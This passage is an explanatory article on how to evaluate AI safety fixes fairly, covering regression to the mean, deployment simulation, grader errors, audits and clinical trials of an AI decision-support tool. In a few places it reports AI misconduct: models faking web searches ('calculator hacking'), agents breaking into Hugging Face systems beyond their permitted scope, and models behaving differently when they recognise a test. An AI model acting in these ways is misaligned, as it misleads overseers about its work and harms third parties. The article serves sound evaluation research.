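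Mengesha and colleagues expect no large increase in public data from these laws, because neither state requires public disclosure of the reports and the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the ones it receives. The break is more likely to appear in regulators' files and companies' internal records than in the public databases, if staff start to log cases that the law requires them to look for.

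A company can preserve the comparison by counting cases under both the old and new definitions for a while. Suppose a new duty leads it to log 120 harmful conversations in a month, 50 of which would have counted before. The company would then compare those 50 with the earlier 200. This removes the effect of the wider definition, but not the effect of any extra effort staff now put into finding cases that meet the old one.

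## Testing a fix on the failures that prompted it

Developers often test a fix on the cases that led them to make it and judge it by how many of those cases the new version handles. Some of the old failures happened by chance, and the old version might have passed those cases on a second try. This is regression to the mean, and it can make a fix look effective even if it does nothing.

### An unchanged model that seems to improve

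Suppose the company behind the assistant tests its model on 10,000 prompts. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has a failure rate rather than a fixed result. On 9,500 of the prompts the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and on the other 500 it does so half the time. The company collects the prompts that failed in one run and gives them to the same model again.

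| | Prompts | Failures in the first run | Failures when the model repeats only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts (fail 1% of the time) | 9,500 | 95 | 1 |
| Hard prompts (fail 50% of the time) | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 10,000 | 345 | 126 |

The model now looks 63% safer, although nobody has changed it, because the company repeated only the prompts that the model failed the first time. If the company also repeated the 9,655 prompts that the model passed, it would find about 219 new failures, which would bring the total back to 345.

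The illusory improvement is larger when chance has more influence on which prompts fail. If every prompt either always failed or never did, the second run would produce 345 failures again. If all 10,000 prompts had the same failure rate of 3.45%, the second run would produce about 12 failures, and the unchanged model would look 97% safer.

The remedy is to rerun the old model as well. Suppose a fix halves the failure rate on every prompt, so that the new model fails about 63 of the 345. That looks like an 82% reduction from the original 345 failures, but the correct figure is 50%, because the old model fails only 126 of those prompts on its second run. Both models need the same settings and grader, or differences in those will also affect the result.

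### Roads treated after a bad year

Road engineers have the same problem, and they can't rerun the past with the fix in place. They tend to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad year, and many such junctions would have had fewer crashes the next year anyway. Engineers usually correct for this with the empirical Bayes method. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues write in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that the method is important whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for studying the site. It also gives more precise estimates when engineers have only two or three years of data.

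The method combines the site's own record with the record of similar sites:

expected crashes = *w* × average for similar sites + (1 − *w*) × crashes recorded at this site

The weight *w* depends on how much of the variation is luck:

*w* = chance variation ÷ (chance variation + real variation between similar sites)

Both kinds of variation are measured as variances. If similar sites barely differ in their true danger, *w* is close to 1 and a bad year at one of them is weak evidence that it is more dangerous than the others. Stanford University's course notes *Regression to the mean* derive the same kind of weighted average for athletes, whose results in one season combine talent and luck.

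MoDOT's *Data-Driven Safety Training*, a presentation by Missouri's transport department, applies the method to 2.18 miles of US Route 50. The department's model predicted 7.27 crashes in three years for a road of that type, and the actual number was 9. The combined estimate was 7.81, which implies a weight of about 0.69 on the prediction:

0.69 × 7.27 + 0.31 × 9 = 7.81

Suppose the state had then improved the road and recorded 6 crashes over the next three years. That would be 33% fewer than the earlier 9, but 23% fewer than the 7.81 that engineers should have expected without the improvement. Regression to the mean would account for 1.2 of the 3 crashes that the improvement seemed to prevent.

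The correction depends on an accurate prediction for similar sites. A national model predicted 9.83 crashes, which Missouri's engineers multiplied by 0.74 to fit local conditions. Without that adjustment, and with the same weight, the estimate would have been about 9.6, making the road look more dangerous than its own record did.

An AI company can use the formula when a rerun is impossible. Suppose its business customers average 4 incidents a month, and it installs a new safeguard for one that had 10 last month. If incidents are independent, the variance due to chance is about equal to the average, 4. If the customers' long-run averages also have a variance of 4, *w* is 0.5 and the company should expect 7 incidents from this customer next month even without the safeguard. A drop from 10 to 7 is no evidence that the safeguard works.

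The formula also reproduces the result for the 10,000 prompts. There *w* is 0.658, so a prompt that has failed once has an estimated failure rate of 0.658 × 3.45% + 0.342 × 100% = 36.5%, and 36.5% of 345 is 126. But calculating *w* requires knowing how much the prompts' failure rates vary, and the easiest way to learn that is to run each prompt more than once.

### What a rerun does not correct

Running the old model again removes the effect of luck, but the test still consists of prompts that the old model tends to fail on. It therefore contains few prompts on which a new model might do worse than the old one.

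Suppose the company retrains its model, and the failure rate on the 500 hard prompts falls from 50% to 10%. But the retraining also creates a new weakness that raises the failure rate on another 500 prompts from 1% to 50%. The table shows how many times each model fails in a fresh run on each set.

| Prompts in the test | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 345 | 390 | 13% more failures |
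| The 345 that the old model failed | 126 | 28 | 77% fewer |
| The 390 that the new model failed | 28 | 131 | More than four times as many |

The new model is slightly worse overall, but it looks much better than the old model when both are tested on the old model's failures, and much worse when both are tested on its own. Neither set shows how the two models compare in ordinary use, even if the runs are repeated a hundred times.

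Developers can make this worse by training the new model on the failures they later use to test it. The model may then learn the right answers to those prompts without learning to handle similar ones.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared a test made of old failures with one made of ordinary conversations. OpenAI, where they work, already had a test of the first kind, called Challenging Prompts, which comes from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

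The alternative is deployment simulation. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message and has the new model write the next answer. A separate grader model checks each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of answers with a given problem is used to forecast how common that problem will be after release. Once the new model is in use, the team runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

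The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so across three changes of model there were 27 cases in which both tests could predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

| Change in the actual rate | Cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
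|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The advantage appears only in the larger changes, which probably matter more for release decisions. Even there, three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a direction, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the Challenging Prompts, a gap that could easily be chance.

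The ties point to a weakness in the older test, though. Extremist content in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It remained rare, but a set of prompts on which both models score perfectly can't detect any increase.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The study also tested how well deployment simulation predicted actual rates, with less impressive results. The team registered its hypotheses and forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. It revised the forecasts with an improved simulation after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

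One hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. It did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66). The score penalised a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual number of failures.

Deployment simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is much weaker evidence than it may seem, because those 11 cases were selected by their outcome. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and picking them afterwards leaves out the cases in which assuming no change works well.

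The comparison with the Challenging Prompts came out better, with more accurate rates for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). But the team found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirmatory. Those forecasts were also fairly easy to beat, because the team had to convert failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts into rates in ordinary use, using a line fitted to just three earlier models.

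The largest error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer prediction.

The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as a different system for generating answers. To check this, it had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.4 had actually done. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since fixed the mismatch it suspects most, but this does not guarantee a better forecast next time.

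Calculator hacking also provides some of the best evidence for the method. GPT-5.1 introduced the behaviour, so developers could not have found examples among the failures of older models. The team later ran its automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the problem. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

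OpenAI tested its own method on conversations that outsiders can't see. The advance registration and the unfavourable results are reasons to trust the study more than a typical product claim. But the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a kind of harm it overlooks would be missing from both. The sample also left out business customers, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

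Replaying a conversation can show whether the warning would appear, but not what the user would have done after seeing it, because the user wrote their next message without it. Evidence about harm still has to come from people who used the new version.

### A test with public conversations

Researchers outside a company can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final answers for 100,000 of them. The resulting misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

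Errors vary widely between behaviours, and an average doesn't show this. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations are a poor guide to what happens when a model spends an hour editing files.

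An outside evaluator could reasonably use WildChat to look for common problems in ordinary chat. Its accuracy for companies other than OpenAI is unknown, because checking it requires their private data.

### A claim about conversations that users flagged

In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model in ChatGPT. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the new model reduced inaccurate claims by 37.3% on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

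The figure's meaning depends on which model gave the flagged answers and whether OpenAI ran the old model again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says only that the users had flagged answers from "prior models".

| Source of the flagged answers | What OpenAI compared with the new model's answers | Reading of the 37.3% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | The original flagged answers | Regression to the mean could account for all of it |
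| GPT-5.3 Instant | Fresh answers from GPT-5.3 Instant | A real improvement on these conversations, which favour the new model because GPT-5.3 Instant had trouble with them |
| Older models | Fresh answers from GPT-5.3 Instant | A fairer comparison, but still a test of older models' weaknesses |

The system card also says that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions. This suggests that OpenAI did run GPT-5.3 Instant again, but the remark applies to the whole card and does not describe this test. The size of the reduction doesn't show whether OpenAI reran the model either, because an unchanged model seemed to improve by 63% in the example with 10,000 prompts.

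The improvement is probably at least partly real, because OpenAI also reports improvements on two sets of prompts that it did not choose from users' complaints. The model made 52.5% fewer false claims on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, and it improved significantly on prompts meant to represent ordinary conversations that involve many facts.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether evaluators count errors per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of a related model. Each claim was 23% more likely to be correct, but answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because the new model made more claims per answer. For example, if an old model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 10% wrong, while a new one makes 13 and gets 7.7% wrong, a company could announce a 23% reduction in the error rate even though both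 models average about one error per answer.

It also matters whether the model could search the web. For flagged conversations, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the previous model, reported a reduction of 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without. The later announcement gives only one figure, without specifying whether the model had web access.

Even with all this information, the test would cover only errors that users had noticed. The more convincing a false answer is, the less likely anyone is to flag it. A model could improve on flagged conversations while making more of the errors that users miss. OpenAI cautions that the flagged conversations are not representative.

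### Failures contain more than their share of grading errors

Some apparent failures are correct answers that the grader wrongly rejected. As a model improves, these make up a larger share of its reported failures, so the failures become less informative about the model. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader catches all 50 wrong answers but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. The grader reports 69 failures, 19 of which (28%) are grading errors. If a better model gets 990 right, the same grader reports about 30 failures, and about 20 of those (two-thirds) are grading errors.

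OpenAI found an extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that many AI companies had used to measure progress. A model has to fix a fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

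In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation detail and so rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In nearly a fifth of the problems, the tests checked for features the description did not specify.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model kept failing. A flawed test can make a model keep failing, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole set. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the rate for the set would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. That is a minimum, since the audit did not check those problems.

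An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept wrong solutions or models that pass because they have seen the answer, since both count as successes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. To measure how reliable a grader is, an evaluator therefore has to check a sample of passes as well as failures.

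Safety tests have similar problems. On the Challenging Prompts for hateful content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5, an apparently significant regression. OpenAI investigated and found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score. The company's rules allow such translations. A developer who had trusted the score might have trained the next model to refuse them.

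### Why selected tests are still necessary

A random sample seldom contains the rarest failures. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and an evaluator would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulated deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. For these behaviours, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke a particular failure.

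Rerunning old failures is also an efficient way to check whether a known problem has returned. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the old model failed 37% of the selected prompts on a second run, compared with 3.45% of all prompts. Reviewers would therefore find about ten times as many failures for the same amount of reading. If a new model still fails most of these prompts, the developers know that the fix has not worked on the cases it was made for, however unusual those cases are.

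A test made of selected cases can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable answers to 17.8% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment. OpenAI estimated from simulated ordinary conversations that about 0.056% of the model's answers would break the same policy, before any other safeguards. The first figure is about 300 times the second, but both can be accurate because they cover different sets of prompts.

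Selected and ordinary conversations can still produce similar safety rankings of models. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from several companies, then compared the result with a ranking from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs among 11 models in the same order. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat answers and might have favoured OpenAI's own products, although using a different OpenAI model as the judge gave almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings match so closely. Petri's scores may depend largely on common faults rather than on the rare, serious ones it tries to provoke.

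Tests based on a single incident need more caution. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later drew on this incident to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

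Running both models was the right comparison, and a fall from 48% to zero is too large to dismiss. But the test concerns a weakness OpenAI already knew about in the earlier generation. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misconduct as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of misconduct, but a developer who knew only the first result might expect far too much of the new model.

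A reconstructed incident may also be easy to recognise as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of cases from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a score of zero failures could understate its failure rate in real use. OpenAI later corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

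### A fairer test of a fix

The evaluator should first run both versions on the old failures, several times each. For the assistant, these might be the 200 harmful conversations that users reported in the month before the safeguard. The grader should not know which version wrote an answer, and a person should check some of the passes and failures. The result shows whether the safeguard responds to the kinds of cases that prompted it.

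The evaluator should next test the fix on failures that the developers have not seen. The simplest way to get them is to set aside every report that arrives after the developers have finished the fix. If the original and fixed versions are both in use by then, the evaluator should collect failures from each and run both versions on both sets. In the retrained model example, a company that did this would not report a 77% improvement.

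The evaluator also needs a recent random sample of ordinary conversations, large enough to include the failures that matter. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts from the example, the old model would fail about 35 and the retrained model about 39, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reading the failures would be more useful than counting them, because about 25 of the retrained model's 39 would come from its new weakness, and the old model would have failed at most one or two prompts of that kind.

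## Finding unreported cases and a fair comparison group

Reports leave out most harms and nearly all cases where nothing went wrong. An evaluator can find some of these by reading cases that nobody reported. To judge the safeguard, the evaluator also needs similar cases where it wasn't in place.

### Random audits

A random audit selects cases regardless of whether anyone complained. Suppose the assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a month, including the 1,000 dangerous ones. A random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten dangerous conversations and, with the safeguard on, about one that ends in harm.

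With only ten cases found, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly total runs from about 480 to 1,840, which is too wide to detect most changes from one month to the next. Reading the conversations at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's work. A simple random audit is therefore best for common problems, or as a first look when nobody knows what to search for.

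For rarer problems, reviewers can use stratified sampling, which here means reading a larger share of the cases that look suspicious. Suppose software flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, including 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. Reviewers then read a random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
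| Reviewed | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Share reviewed (sampling fraction) | 10% | About 1% | |
| Dangerous conversations found | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| Weight (1 ÷ sampling fraction) | 10 | 99.5 | |
| **Estimated total (found × weight)** | **900** | **About 100** | **About 1,000** |

Each dangerous conversation found in the flagged sample represents 10, and each one found in the unflagged sample represents about 100. An evaluator who forgot these weights would divide 91 by 10,500 and, from that rate, estimate 8,700 dangerous conversations a month. With the weights, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 130, compared with about 310 for a simple random sample of the same size. The evaluator knows the weights exactly because they set the sampling fractions, unlike someone who weights reports by guessed reporting probabilities.

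Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one dangerous conversation found in the unflagged sample. A sample like this has about a 37% chance of containing no dangerous conversations, which would give an estimated total of about 900. It has a 37% chance of containing one, for a total of about 1,000, and a 26% chance of containing more, for a total of about 1,100 or higher. Reading all 5,000 flagged conversations would remove the other source of error but would not reduce this one.

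Each mistake in the unflagged group also counts 100 times in the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, they will report about ten extra finds in that group, and the estimated total will double. A second reviewer should check every find in that group. Poor screening software makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

An evaluator can tell from reading a conversation whether it was dangerous, but often can't tell what happened to the user. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion apps, found that users with more flagged interactions did not necessarily have worse mental-health trajectories. To count harms, the evaluator has to follow up with the users or link the conversations to other records.

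### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no harm still leaves room for some. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which works out at roughly

highest plausible risk = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for series of more than 30 cases.

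Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of an early version, in which Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and the staff found no unsafe response in the other 99. By the rule of three, up to 3% of responses could still have been unsafe. If clinicians used the tool 600 times a day, up to 18 of those responses could be unsafe.

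A larger review of a later version did find unsafe responses. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which experts judged 1,000 responses that came with the tool's most serious alert. They rated 11 as unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 as somewhat so. Because all of these responses came with that alert, the rates are not directly comparable with the early version's. But if 1.1% of the early version's responses had been unsafe, an audit of 99 would have had about a one in three chance of finding none.

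The rule works poorly for comparing two safeguards. If one has no failures in 300 cases and another has none in 3,000, the rule gives limits of 1% and 0.1%, but the data don't show that the second is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule in comparisons can lead decision makers to incoherent assessments.

### Three methods on the same hospital records

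The most direct way to see what reports miss is to use several methods on the same cases. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) did this in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, using the records of 795 randomly selected patients at three American hospitals. They counted injuries from medical care that led to extra monitoring, treatment, a hospital stay or death.

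| Method | Adverse events found | Share of the 393 found |
|---|---|---|
| Structured chart review | 354 | 90% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The chart reviewers looked for triggers, clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated further, and a doctor confirmed each event. The automated indicators used only the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge.

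All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety cannot easily explain why there were only four reports. None of the four concerned any of the 22 events in the two most serious categories. Four reports are too few to show that severity makes no difference to reporting, but their absence from these categories is another reason to check the assumption that the worst cases are reported.

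The chart review also missed some events. According to the published counts, it found four of the eight events that ended in death, and the automated indicators found the other four. At one hospital, a team also searched everything on file about the same patients. Of the patients that search identified as having an adverse event, the chart review found 94.9%, the automated indicators 5.8% and the voluntary reports none.

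The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the chart-review method, partly funded the study, and all its authors had ties to the institute. But other work has found similar results. A 2016 review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the events that trigger-based review finds. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* reported an adverse drug event rate of 28.75% with triggers and 0.77% with spontaneous reports.

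Two audits are comparable only if they measure harm in the same way. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) note in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* that published adverse event rates vary widely. An evaluator should therefore use the same definitions, and preferably the same reviewers, before and after a fix. The reviewers should not know which cases had the fix.

A routine audit can be small if the harm is common. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 randomly selected records every month for four years at a 650-bed university hospital in Sweden (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*). If a third of admissions had adverse events, as Classen and colleagues found in the United States, 20 records would include six or seven affected patients, whereas 20 of the assistant's conversations would almost never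 include a dangerous one.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again. Suppose users report 50 harms in a month, a separate audit finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The audit found 20 of the 50 reported harms, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all harms, its 40 finds imply a total of 100:

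estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists contain 70 different harms, so an estimated 30 are on neither. The method takes little effort if the lists already exist, but staff have to match the cases correctly. If they miss five of the 20 matches, the estimated total rises from 100 to 133.

The calculation assumes that a reported harm is no more likely than any other to appear in the audit. This assumption often fails because severe cases are easier to notice by any method. In the following example, 200 harms occurred, but the combined figures are the same as before.

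| | Reported | Found by audit | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 |
| Mild harms | 20 | 16 | 2 | 160 |
| All harms together | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Most of the cases that appear on both lists are severe harms, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. As a result, estimating all harms together gives only half the true total. Estimating severe and mild harms separately gives the right total in this example, but the estimate for mild harms depends on just two matches between the lists. With only one match, that estimate would be 320.

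The estimate is instead too high if auditors skip conversations that another team is already handling because of a complaint, since skipping them reduces the overlap between the audit and the complaints.

A random audit avoids the problem in principle, because severity doesn't affect which conversations it includes. But to find 40 of 100 harms, a random audit would have to cover about 40% of the assistant's traffic, and an evaluator with that much data could apply weights instead of using capture–recapture. Capture–recapture is more useful when both lists come from targeted searches or from separate organisations, such as a company's complaints and a helpline's records. If the two lists are similar, such as two databases built from the same news stories, the estimated total will be much too low.

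### Comparing cases with controls

Even after finding the missing harms, the evaluator needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the safeguard. The target trial described earlier would provide one. When the evaluator cannot run that trial, a case-control study is a substitute that takes less work. It starts with cases that ended in harm and compares them with controls, a sample of cases that did not.

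Suppose only the newer version of the app has the safeguard, and each version has 1,000 dangerous conversations in a month. Of these, 400 end in harm without the safeguard and 100 with it. The evaluator takes all 500 as cases and draws 500 controls from the 1,500 dangerous conversations that ended without harm.

| | Safeguard on | Safeguard off | Odds of having the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
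| Controls | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |

Dividing 0.25 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of one sixth, the same as in the full data. If the evaluator instead draws the controls from all dangerous conversations, whatever their outcome, half will have the safeguard. The controls' odds of having it are then 1, and dividing 0.25 by 1 gives 0.25, the risk ratio. The risk ratio is usually more useful when harm is common.

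The case-control design saves the most work when harm is rare and each case takes hours to investigate. Its weak point is the choice of controls, who must come from the same population as the cases. If the company took its controls only from paying users, 90% of whom had the new version, the odds ratio would fall to about 0.03 and the safeguard would look far more effective than it is. If the cases come from complaints, the safeguard must also not affect whether harmed users complain.

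The test-negative design tries to account for differences in who seeks help. Researchers often use it to study vaccines. Among patients who saw a doctor with similar symptoms and were tested, they compare vaccination rates between those who tested positive and those who tested negative. Suppose a flu vaccine halves infections, but vaccinated people are twice as likely as others to see a doctor when ill. Doctors would then see flu cases at the same rate in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which would hide the vaccine's effect. If the vaccine doesn't affect other illnesses, vaccinated people would see a doctor for those at twice the rate of others, so comparing flu patients with patients who tested negative corrects for the difference.

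| | 10,000 vaccinated people | 10,000 unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Flu infections | 100 | 200 |
| Positive flu tests | 40 | 40 |
| Similar illnesses with other causes | 500 | 500 |
| Negative flu tests | 200 | 100 |

The odds ratio is (40 ÷ 40) ÷ (200 ÷ 100) = 0.5, which is correct because the difference in doctor visits affects positive and negative tests equally and cancels out. Counting only positive tests would wrongly suggest that the vaccine does nothing.

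The design also has a selection problem, because it tests only people who seek care. Suppose the vaccine also makes flu milder, so that only 20 of the 100 vaccinated people with flu see a doctor. The odds ratio falls to 0.25, and the vaccine appears to prevent 75% of infections instead of 50%. The 75% is a fair estimate of how well the vaccine prevents flu bad enough to need a doctor, but not of how well it prevents infection.

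For the assistant, the controls could be complaints about something the safeguard cannot affect, such as lost chat histories. The comparison works if the safeguard changes people's willingness to complain about harm and about lost histories by the same factor. It will fail if users who ignored a warning are too embarrassed to report the harm that followed. This may be the best design available to an evaluator who has only complaints, but they should treat the result as provisional.

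### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled study compares the same people at different times, which removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same. Suppose 60 users each came to harm once during a period in which the safeguard was on half the time. If the safeguard had no effect, about 30 harms would happen with it on and 30 with it off. If 12 happened with it on and 48 with it off, the rate ratio is 12 ÷ 48 = 0.25.

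The design needs data only on people who came to harm, so there is less to collect. It works best for sudden harms and for safeguards that switch on and off. It fails if a harm affects whether the safeguard is on afterwards, for example because the company turns it on for users who complain. A fatal harm also cuts short the period in which the safeguard might have been on.

Researchers studying an AI system can make a closer comparison by replaying a conversation with one message changed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) branched 482 conversations at the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 on a scale of concern. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one lowered the score of that reply, and replacing the reply itself with a safer one lowered the score of the chatbot's next reply.

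The second result is probably more reliable because the experimenters did not choose the next reply for its score. They chose the first reply for its high score, so regression to the mean could explain some of the drop if they compared the new reply with the original. A language model scored the replies in both experiments, and neither shows what a real user would have done.

### A randomised trial in Nairobi

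Random assignment gives the clearest answer because chance alone decides who gets the safeguard. Penda's AI Consult has been tested this way twice. It uses an AI to check people rather than protecting people from an AI, but evaluating it raises much the same problems.

In the earlier study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran in shadow mode for the other half, logging the warnings it would have given without showing them to anyone. Korom and colleagues then asked 108 doctors to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

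Shadow mode showed that in the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts corrected only slightly more problems than those who did not. Error rates alone could not have shown this. Penda's staff judged that the alerts were mostly sound and that clinicians were ignoring them, so they started coaching clinicians instead of rewriting the alerts.

The results for patients were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors had rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make the care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

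Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial mainly to measure what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment probably had such a large effect because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a little harm.

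Notes were again better with the tool. The Gates Foundation funded this trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but some of the trial's authors work for Penda.

A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a serious illness in a child who "would have just gone home". She may well be right, and her account is consistent with the trial's results. But one case cannot show how often clinicians catch such illnesses without the tool, or how often its advice misleads them.

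The trial was also small for the effect it was meant to detect. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial needs about 11,000 independent patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than independent patients would. If differences between clinicians accounted for 1% of the variation in outcomes, 9,347 patients would be equivalent to only about 4,900 independent ones.

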